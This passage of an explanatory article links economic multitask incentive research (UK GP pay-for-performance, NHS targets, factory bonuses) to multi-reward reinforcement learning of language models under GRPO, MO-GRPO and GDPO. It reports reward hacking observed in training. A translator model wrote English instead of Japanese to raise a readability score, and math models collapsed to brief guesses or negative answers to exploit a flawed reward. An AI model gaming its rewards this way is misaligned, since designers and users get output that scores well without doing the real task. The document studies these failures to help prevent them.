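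Let the three tasks be teaching basic skills, encouraging curiosity and drilling exam technique, with values (1, 1, 0), since drilling is worth nothing in itself. A test that responds only to basic skills, m = (1, 0, 0), achieves half of the possible gain. Adding essays that respond half as strongly to curiosity, m = (1, 0.5, 0), raises the share to 90%. If the first test instead responds to drilling as strongly as to basic skills, m = (1, 0, 1), the share drops to 25%, because half of the teacher's effort goes into drilling.

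Noise reduces the gain further. With rσ² = 1, the test of basic skills alone achieves a quarter of the possible gain instead of a half. Testing pupils more often could raise this towards a half but no higher, because repeating the test doesn't change what it measures. A separate measure of curiosity could remove the distortion if the school gave it equal weight. If the school paid three times as much for basic skills as for curiosity, the combination would achieve 80% of the possible gain.

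Distorted incentives can encourage deception. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) repeats an example from a 1994 paper by Baker and colleagues, in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair. This gives the mechanics a reason to tell customers that their cars need repairs when they don't.

### Paid and unpaid care in British general practice

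In 2004 the British government began to pay family doctors for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme linked up to 25% of their income to 76 clinical indicators and 70 others. The designers chose so many indicators partly to keep doctors from concentrating on too few activities.

In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues studied the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They compared 23 paid indicators with 19 unpaid ones. For each, they projected the trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and measured how far actual care departed from it. The table gives the average departures in percentage points.

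| Type of care | First year of payment | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid: tests and recording | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid: prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid: tests and recording | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid: prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, the paid care improved and the unpaid care stayed on trend. By the third year, both kinds of unpaid care had fallen below trend, although they were still improving. Doran and colleagues describe the harm as small.

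Whether the scheme harmed unpaid care depends on how the earlier trend is projected. Among patients with high blood pressure, the share with a recorded blood glucose test, which was unpaid, rose from 25% to 46% between 2000–01 and 2002–03. Continuing that trend would have brought it to 91% by 2006–07, but the actual figure was 78%. Doctors may have shifted their effort to paid work, or such rapid improvement may simply have been unsustainable. The paid indicators also declined relative to their trends after the first year, which suggests a general slowdown. Because the scheme started everywhere at once, there were no practices outside it for comparison. Doran and colleagues checked that their method predicted the last year before the scheme well, but this is weak evidence that it could predict four years ahead.

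More recent evidence weakens the case that the scheme brought benefits, but doesn't settle whether it did harm. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Paid indicators were typically 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 points above after three. For unpaid indicators, the typical change after three years was −1.9 points, but this figure comes from Doran and colleagues' data, so it isn't independent confirmation. The decline was mostly in simple tests and recording (−4.3), with almost none in treatment (−0.2).

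Ho and colleagues cite studies in which paying for an activity in one group of patients was associated with more of it in groups the payment did not cover. Examples include recording risk factors and advising smokers to quit. In the terms of the model, C₁₂ can be negative, perhaps because a practice that has set up a routine for some patients may find it easy to use for all.

Removing the payments had a larger effect than introducing them. Three years after the payments ended, recorded care across 31 indicators was 12.8 points below trend. For 14 sets of indicators with data on both changes, the typical gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the typical loss after it ended was 3.9. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model keeps the worker's tastes fixed, so it would predict a return to the level before the payments began. Ho and colleagues suggest that the money may have weakened doctors'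 own motivation. If so, paying doctors reduced the effort they would make without pay. Ho and colleagues also warn that doctors may have stopped recording care they still gave.

The same doubt applies to the gains. In the study by Doran and colleagues, five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked. Coleman (2010), in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, argues from observational evidence that payments meant to increase advice on quitting only made doctors more likely to record giving it. Ho and colleagues also report that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and tended to be at the target.

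The designers' weights were another source of distortion. In *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012) compared the payment for each indicator with the lives and years of healthy life that the indicator could be expected to save, and found no relation. Doctors who allocated their effort according to the payments would therefore have misallocated it even if every indicator had been accurate.

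The evidence on patients' health, which is closer to the true objective, is mixed. Ho and colleagues report that, for the conditions in the scheme, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell by about 8% over three years relative to other admissions, but other policies were changing at the same time. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than expected from a comparison with other countries.

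### Targets in the English health service

Doctors in the payment scheme could lose income, while managers elsewhere in the English health service could lose their jobs. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each organisation, summarising about 50 kinds of target in a single score. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare this system with Soviet central planning and describe three kinds of gaming that had been common there.

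In output distortion, people sacrifice something unmeasured, such as quality, to reach a target. In a threshold effect, those already above a target have no reason to stay far above it. In a ratchet effect, planners base next year's target on this year's result, so a manager who does very well this year faces a harder target next year. Doran and colleagues offer something like a threshold effect as one explanation for the plateau among family doctors, since most practices passed the level for maximum payment on most indicators in the first year.

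Bevan and Hood's English example is a target that patients should be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that patients often could not book more than 48 hours ahead. Refusing such bookings met the target but made it harder to plan a visit. The anecdote shows that this happened, but not how common it was.

The companion article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) found that reported performance improved on the key targets, with signs that some organisations had manipulated data to achieve this. The improvement is hard to separate from the manipulation because a report that a target has been met can mean very different things. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities: care is good throughout, measured care is good at the expense of the rest, the organisation has met the target in a way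 that defeats its purpose, or somebody has falsified the data. They also conclude from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will avoid significant distortion.

### An experiment with factory bonuses

Doran and colleagues could only observe a scheme that the government had designed. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran their own experiment in Chinese factories, introducing bonuses for the quantity of output. Managers observed only quantity. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge, so they could measure the unrewarded task without turning it into a target. The working-paper version reports more than 2,200 data points on 126 workers.

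With the bonus, workers whose basic pay was a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Among workers already paid by the piece, the bonus raised quantity only slightly and had no clear effect on quality. Hong and colleagues find this consistent with their version of the multitask model. Piece-rate workers may have already shifted most of the effort they were willing to move from quality to quantity. Similarly, in the earlier table, once the teacher has stopped encouraging curiosity, a higher bonus for test results cannot reduce that effort further. An employer who tests a new bonus only on piece-rate workers could wrongly conclude that bonuses do not damage quality.

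Their result is also less typical than the theory might suggest. In a 2015 version of the paper, they contrast their sharp evidence of a trade-off with "most prior studies", which had not found one. Whether tasks compete therefore needs to be checked in each workplace. The factory study gives good evidence that a bonus can damage an unmeasured task, but the evidence from general practice is consistent with anything from a modest loss to no loss.

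### What carries over to software agents

An AI system has no aversion to an uncertain income, so r = 0 and the risk term disappears from the formula. In the numerical example, this raises the best rate from 0.29 to 0.5. Competition between the tasks keeps the rate below 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion, and their result on home renovation holds without it.

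Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect this research to AI. A human worker arrives with her own interests, while an AI agent gets its goal from its designer. The agent can still have a conflict of interest with people because its goal is the stated reward. When that reward differs from what people want, the agent can gain at their expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue that designers often treat several tasks as one. For example, a designer may treat fetching coffee as a single task, though the robot must also avoid hurting the people in its way.

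Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a self-driving car as an example of tasks that differ in measurability. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Much as Holmstrom and Milgrom advised for teachers, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the designer may need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best, or in some cases leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

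But the advice needs adjusting for software, which doesn't tire. Instead of effort, its tasks can compete for the length of an answer, computing time or the capacity of a small network. If they don't compete for anything, C₁₂ is zero and rewarding one task need not harm the other.

Lowering a reward also works differently when effort is no burden to the agent. An agent that simply maximises α times its speed behaves the same way for every positive α. A lower α helps only if the agent has something to weigh against speed, such as another reward. Many methods for training language models add this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model then resembles the teacher on a fixed salary. It may add safety warnings to its answers without being rewarded for them, and the weaker the reward for brevity relative to the penalty, the more of this unrewarded behaviour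 is likely to survive training. This is an analogy, and we cannot use the field studies of doctors and factory workers to estimate the size of the effect in language models.

Some kinds of gaming also don't carry over to trained agents. In the ratchet effect, a manager holds back this year to get an easier target next year. An agent trained on a fixed reward can't do this, though it might if the designer kept revising the reward and the agent could anticipate the revisions.

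Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an AI counterpart to giving the agent ownership, which they call selling the firm to the agent. An owner bears all the consequences of a decision, so the AI would have to be given people's full set of values, which is the original problem again. They suggest a partial version. For example, a system that labels photographs on a social network could receive some reward for the size of the network or for avoiding bad publicity, because an offensive label would probably shrink the network and attract bad publicity. Such broad measures would penalise some harms that the designer failed to list, but they are still proxies.

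The largest difference may be that courts, customs and conscience fill the gaps in a person's instructions but not in a robot's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person, both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot has no reason to avoid it. The person walks around it because she knows she could lose money, her reputation or her job if she broke it, and because she would feel guilty. Doctors and factory workers are under similar constraints, so studies of them may understate how badly an agent without those constraints would behave under the same incentives.

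Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, before language models had learned so much from human text. A current model has read a great deal about vases and may well steer a robot around one without a specific reward for doing so. It therefore starts out putting more effort into unrewarded tasks than their robot did, and a designer who trains it on a few measured rewards has more of that effort to lose.

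## How can the scale of rewards make training ignore one of them?

When a designer adds two rewards together, each reward's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary from one answer to the next. If one reward varies far more than the other, training can follow it and neglect the other, even if the designer gave them equal weights and meant them to count equally.

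### How GRPO turns several rewards into one update

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model first writes a group of answers to the same question, typically between four and 32. The training program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which measures their spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

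A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R), where R = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K.

The program then raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. Because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, it doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward. This simplicity helped make it popular.

Suppose the question-answering assistant's approval score runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, while correctness is still 0 or 1. The table shows four invented answers to one question, with advantages calculated using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.

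| Answer | Correctness | Approval | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.78 | −0.06 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.31 | 0.52 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.78 | −1.33 |

GRPO gives the largest advantage to C, which is wrong but popular. It gives A and D the same advantage, because D's extra point of approval makes up for its wrong answer. The scale of each reward acts as a weight, so if approval had stayed between 0 and 1, the totals for A, B, C and D would have been 1.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and B would have come first.

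For the last column, the program subtracts each reward's mean, divides by that reward's standard deviation, and then adds the results. Multiplying approval by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the factor of ten cancels and B comes first on either scale.

### Why the reward with the larger spread dominates

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If the correlation is close to 1, the update changes the probabilities of answers almost as it would if that reward were the only one. If it is close to 0, the reward has little effect on the update.

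Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward Rᵢ, σ that of the total, and Xᵢ the sum of the covariances between Rᵢ and the other rewards. The covariance of Rᵢ with the total is σᵢ² + Xᵢ, and dividing the total by σ divides this covariance by σ as well. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ).

If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.10. Their correlations with the advantage are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward with the smaller standard deviation has almost no influence.

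Normalising each reward before adding them up, which Ichihara and colleagues call MO-GRPO, gives every reward in the sum a standard deviation of 1. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards. The proofs assume very large groups, but the same formulas hold in a small group with the group's own standard deviations and covariances.

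Correlated rewards change the picture. The table applies both formulas to rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5.

| Correlation between the two rewards | GRPO: narrow reward | GRPO: wide reward | MO-GRPO: either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

When the rewards support each other, optimising the wide one also tends to improve the narrow one. When they conflict, the narrow reward's correlation with the advantage can become negative, so the update tends to favour answers that do worse on it. For two rewards, this happens whenever the correlation between them is below −σ₁/σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the narrow and wide rewards. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, a correlation just below −0.2 is enough. Under MO-GRPO, both rewards stay positively correlated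 with the advantage unless they are exact opposites.

A wide spread also doesn't show that a reward is informative. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, an agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The same action was best on average for all three, so the agent faced no trade-off. GRPO still learned slowly or failed on the two less noisy rewards, because the noisiest one dominated the total. MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner.

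### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues also trained three language models, each with about three billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT, a network that scores translation accuracy, and jReadability, a readability score for Japanese text. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared each model's translations with those of the same model before training. A win rate above 50% means that it chose the trained model's translations more often.

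| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

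GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, but the judge rated only Llama worse after training than before. If hacking means falling below the starting policy, only the Llama run counts as hacking.

After GRPO training, Llama was given a sentence about technology changing people's lives to translate into Japanese, and it wrote a simpler English sentence instead. This output scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model wrote a Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The English sentence therefore had the higher total, 1.56 against 1.09. Both measures contributed to the problem, since the English sentence scored 0.59 higher for readability and only 0.12 lower for accuracy.

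The measured spreads fit the theory. For Llama's translations of four kinds of test text, the standard deviation of readability was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of accuracy. These figures are only a rough guide, because they compare translations of different sentences, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same sentence. At a ratio of 3, accuracy's correlation with the advantage would be 0.32 if the two rewards were uncorrelated, and negative if the correlation between them were below −0.33. Ichihara and colleagues found a negative but weakening correlation between the rewards during MO-GRPO training. This may be why accuracy fell under GRPO instead of just failing to improve.

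Llama again learned to avoid the target language when translating into Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues then fixed the readability measure by adding a large penalty for text in any language other than Chinese. The table shows Llama's results with and without this fix. Before training, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese.

| Training | Non-Chinese outputs, original measure | Win rate | Non-Chinese outputs, repaired measure | Win rate |
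|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Repairing the measure helped about as much as normalising the rewards, and doing both added little. But normalising the rewards doesn't require anyone to notice the trick first, as repairing the measure does.

Ichihara and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older data, and kept them fixed during training. The rewards therefore seem to need a sensible scale, but not normalisation within each group. However, fixed estimates can become wrong when the kind of text changes.

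The problem is not universal. With a larger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without reducing accuracy. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. No human judges took part in any of these tests, so the win rates depend on how one language model judged the translations.

### When different combinations of rewards look alike

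*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different weakness in GRPO, which can arise even when all the rewards have the same scale. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4142. The advantages are the same as before, so satisfying both objectives produces no stronger update than satisfying one.

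Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward before adding them together, as MO-GRPO does. In the first case, the reward that only one answer earned contributes ±0.7071 and the other contributes nothing. In the second case, both rewards contribute, so the advantages are ±1.4142. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that updates don't grow as the designer adds rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

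GDPO doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that every total is 1, and state that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. The normalised scores, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), are non-zero, but they cancel when added. The same happens whenever every answer earns exactly one of two such rewards. For example, if each of an assistant's answers is either correct but too long or short but wrong, GDPO doesn't train it to prefer the correct ones any more than GRPO does.

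The first GDPO experiment trained models to use tools, which means calling outside programs to complete a task. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was either 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

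Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a variant some developers use. The smaller model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. Ichihara and colleagues prove that leaving out this division doesn't change a reward's correlation with the advantage, so that correlation can't explain the difference from ordinary GRPO. A likely explanation is that the division also balances questions against each other. When the answers to a question are equally correct and differ only in format, the division enlarges the small differences in their rewards. Without it, these differences count for little beside those on questions where correctness varies by several points.

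For mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The clearest gains were on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
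| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy on these problems but didn't prevent it. Some users may still accept this loss in exchange for shorter answers, since the untrained models exceeded the length limit on 71% to 92% of AIME attempts.

On programming tasks with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length, models trained with GDPO had pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than models trained with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but the GDPO models wrote programs with fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

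### Replications and a disagreement

Other groups have found larger effects. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained a model to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good prose. On a benchmark of accuracy and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after training on the plain sum of the rewards, and 52.0 when each reward was normalised first. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares the two approaches on mathematics, with the model's certainty about its own answers as one of the rewards. Accuracy peaked early and then declined with the plain sum, but stayed at its peak with separate normalisation.

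Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a model for accuracy and for the number of tokens it produced at each step. On school mathematics problems, their full method reached 90.3% accuracy at 5.58 tokens per step. Without normalising the two rewards separately, it reached 85.3% accuracy at 4.96 tokens per step. They suggest that the accuracy reward, which was either −1 or 1, outweighed the finer differences in speed. That would explain the loss of speed but not the five-point drop in accuracy, so scale is probably only part of the reason.

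*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) gives more reason to doubt that equal influence is important. The researchers trained four programming models with seven rewards and compared the average share of problems that each solved at the first attempt.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
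| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO roughly tied with GRPO except in the largest model. CorrGRPO sums the rewards as GRPO does, but divides by a number based on the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. Since this number is the same for every answer to a question, CorrGRPO can change how much each question counts but not which answers the update favours, so a reward that GRPO ignores within a group remains ignored. CorrGRPO still did best, which suggests that the rewards' unequal influence was not the main obstacle in this task. Several of the rewards also depended on one another, since a program must run before it can pass a test, so progress on one often helped the next. The comparison comes from the inventors of CorrGRPO, and other groups have yet to repeat it.

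### Equal influence is not equal importance

A designer may want one objective, such as safety, to count more than another, such as style, but normalisation removes any priority the original scales expressed. Multiplying a reward by a weight before normalising it has no effect, because the division cancels the weight. The designer can instead weight the normalised scores, as Liu and colleagues do, but must still choose the weights. Ichihara and colleagues used equal weights throughout and acknowledge that this can be wrong when priorities differ or one reward model is less reliable than another.

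Giving rewards equal influence can also mean that training achieves very little. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. GRPO raised the Qwen model's score on the reward model from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting point as the best result when two important objectives conflict, but a designer who cared mainly about answer quality might consider the training run wasted.

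Each additional reward also dilutes the rest. With five uncorrelated, normalised rewards, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, however important it is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of notes on training runs, reports a failed attempt to use GDPO with five rewards and attributes the failure to this kind of dilution. Three modified versions also failed, one after running out of memory. These brief notes from one project show that the method can fail in practice, but they are weak evidence about why.

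Normalisation can make training favour a wrong answer over a correct one that earned the same total reward. Suppose that, of eight answers, four are correct and seven are short, and the only long answer is correct. Under the plain sum, the long correct answer and a short wrong answer both earn 1 and have the same advantage. After normalisation, the long correct answer scores 0.94 for correctness and −2.47 for brevity, a total of −1.54. A short wrong answer scores −0.94 and 0.35, a total of −0.58, so the update favours the wrong answer. Brevity counts for more here because only one answer in the group lacks it.

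When a continuous reward barely varies, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, other things being equal. This result concerns a single total reward, but MO-GRPO and GDPO divide each reward by its own standard deviation, so one nearly constant reward could add noise even when the total varies widely.

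Changing a reward's scale does not fix a flaw in what it measures. The accuracy reward used by Ye and colleagues counted a statement about an image only if it was true and described something a person could point to. When they dropped the second condition but kept the normalisation, the model learned to fill its descriptions with fluent remarks about mood and beauty. Its score for accuracy and completeness fell to 39.2, below the untrained model's 43.3.

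Equalising the spreads of the rewards also does not make the objectives equally difficult. Liu and colleagues found that models often pursued the easier reward even when it had a lower weight. Li and colleagues later found that MO-GRPO can collapse in the same way as a plain sum of the rewards.

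## Why does training settle on the reward that is easiest to earn?

Writing a short answer is easier than solving a mathematics problem. If each earns a point, a model can earn the point for brevity on almost every attempt but the point for correctness only sometimes. Li and colleagues call the reward for the main task primary and the reward for a desired side property, such as brevity, auxiliary. They argue that treating the two alike in training can make a model give up the main task, even when both rewards are accurate and have the same scale.

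### A choice between two strategies

The mathematical model has one question and three strategies, one of which earns nothing and soon disappears. Of the other two, the auxiliary strategy, such as guessing in a few words, always earns the auxiliary reward. The primary strategy, such as working through the problem, is meant to earn the primary reward but may fail.

The task has two parameters. Compatibility, η, is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and in this model it is the same for both strategies. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary strategy earns the primary reward when its answer does not earn both. The table shows the outcomes for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

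| Outcome | Auxiliary strategy | Primary strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η = 0.10 | η = 0.10 |
| Auxiliary reward only | 1 − η = 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ = 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09 |
| Average sum of the rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward, weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The primary strategy earns the primary reward 91% of the time, but its average summed reward is still 0.09 lower than the auxiliary strategy's, because it earns nothing in the other 9% of cases while the auxiliary strategy always earns something. If the designer cares nine times as much about the primary reward as about the auxiliary one, the primary strategy is far better.

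### Symmetric aggregation

An aggregation rule is symmetric if swapping the scores leaves the result unchanged, so that a point for brevity counts exactly as much as a point for correctness. Write f(1,0) for the value of an answer that earns only the primary reward and f(0,0) for one that earns neither. Under any symmetric rule, the auxiliary strategy's average exceeds the primary strategy's by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

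This is positive if η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule values one reward above none.

By Theorem 1, GRPO then moves towards choosing the auxiliary strategy every time, whichever strategy was more common at the start. The theorem applies to symmetric rules under which earning another reward never lowers an answer's value. Its proof follows the average update and ignores random variation between groups. Raising an answer's reward never lowers its advantage, so the strategy with the better rewards also has the higher average advantage. Its lead then compounds because GRPO learns only from answers the model currently writes, so a more common strategy contributes more to the next update.

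Compounding can favour the primary strategy for a while. Li and colleagues computed the case in the table for a model that starts by choosing the primary strategy 45% of the time and the auxiliary one 5% of the time. The primary strategy became more common at first and then less common, so the true reward rose before falling towards 0.19, as Goodhart's law predicts. The auxiliary strategy took about 10,000 updates to reach a probability of 99%, and in another case it took a million. A real training run may stop long before it reaches the end point the theorem describes.

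The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the auxiliary strategy has the higher average sum by construction. It shows that GRPO's normalisation and an unfavourable start don't prevent it from finding that strategy. The model also leaves out a third kind of answer, which is short but properly worked out. A strategy that always kept answers short and was right more than 10% of the time would have an average sum above 1.10, so it would score higher than guessing on the plain sum. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether training discovers such answers.

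### When the selection counts as hacking

Li and colleagues say that an aggregation rule exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that is best under the rule, some other policy has a lower aggregated reward but a higher true reward. This applies the earlier idea of a hackable pair to the policy that training aims for.

If only the primary reward matters to the designer, choosing the auxiliary strategy counts as hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true reward is a weighted sum with a larger weight on the primary reward, it counts as hacking when

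ρ × (primary weight) > (auxiliary weight).

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this holds as long as ρ is above 0.11. If a problem is so hard that ρ is 0.05, a brief guess is the better choice even by the true reward, so choosing it is not hacking. There is also no hacking if the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 and ρ is 0.8, because 0.55 × 0.8 is 0.44, which is less than 0.45. Whether the same trained behaviour is a failure therefore depends partly on the designer's weights.

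### Brevity and negative answers in mathematics

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for giving a negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. This second auxiliary reward imitates a flaw in a grading program.

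The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. The minimum rule gives each answer the lower of its two rewards, so an answer must earn both. During training, the Lagrangian method raises the weight on the auxiliary reward while fewer than half of the answers earn that reward, and lowers it otherwise. Gating, explained below, gives the auxiliary reward only to correct answers.

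| Training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum rule | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
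| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

After training on the plain sum with the brevity reward, the models' answers averaged nine tokens, enough for a template and a guessed number. With the other auxiliary reward, nearly all their final answers were negative. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, gave almost the same results, so a difference in scale between the rewards was not the cause. Theorem 1 does not cover MO-GRPO. In the two-strategy model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can stay with the primary strategy once η exceeds about 0.18, depending on where training starts.

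The brevity result does not count as reward hacking under the stricter definition, which requires a result worse than the starting policy. The 4B model scored 0.076 before training on the sum and 0.220 after. The untrained model's score was low partly because answers were limited to 512 tokens. Its answers averaged 497, so the limit must have cut many of them off before the final result. Averaged over single attempts, the trained model's bare guesses were right 21% of the time, while the untrained model's longer answers were right 5% of the time. Early in training, guessing may therefore have been the better option even for correctness.

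The sum's ranking of policies doesn't fully explain the collapse either. The 4B model trained with gating gave answers that were both correct and short 33% of the time. If it had also broken off with a guess whenever it was about to reach 200 tokens, all of its answers would have been short and at least 33% correct, for an average sum of at least 1.33. The collapsed model's average sum was 1.21, so training on the sum had missed a policy that was better for both correctness and the sum itself.

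This is probably because a model that only guesses, without showing any working, no longer produces the worked solutions it would need to learn from. The Lagrangian runs support this explanation. Once most answers earned the auxiliary reward, the method reduced that reward's weight to zero within about twenty steps, but the models did not recover even when trained on correctness alone. In the negative-answer setting, the method's target was also unreasonable because it required half of all answers to be negative.

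The minimum rule has a different weakness. It gives no reward for a brief wrong answer, but also none for a long correct one, so a model that can solve a problem only at length gets no credit, while a lucky guess gets the full reward. When the rule combined correctness with a reward for negative answers, the models could earn reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution. The smaller model learned less than when it was rewarded for correctness alone, and the larger one gave negative answers 76% of the time.

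Li and colleagues also tried keeping the plain sum and adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and one a hundred times stronger prevented almost all learning. They report no results for penalties in between.

### Why a small weight is not enough

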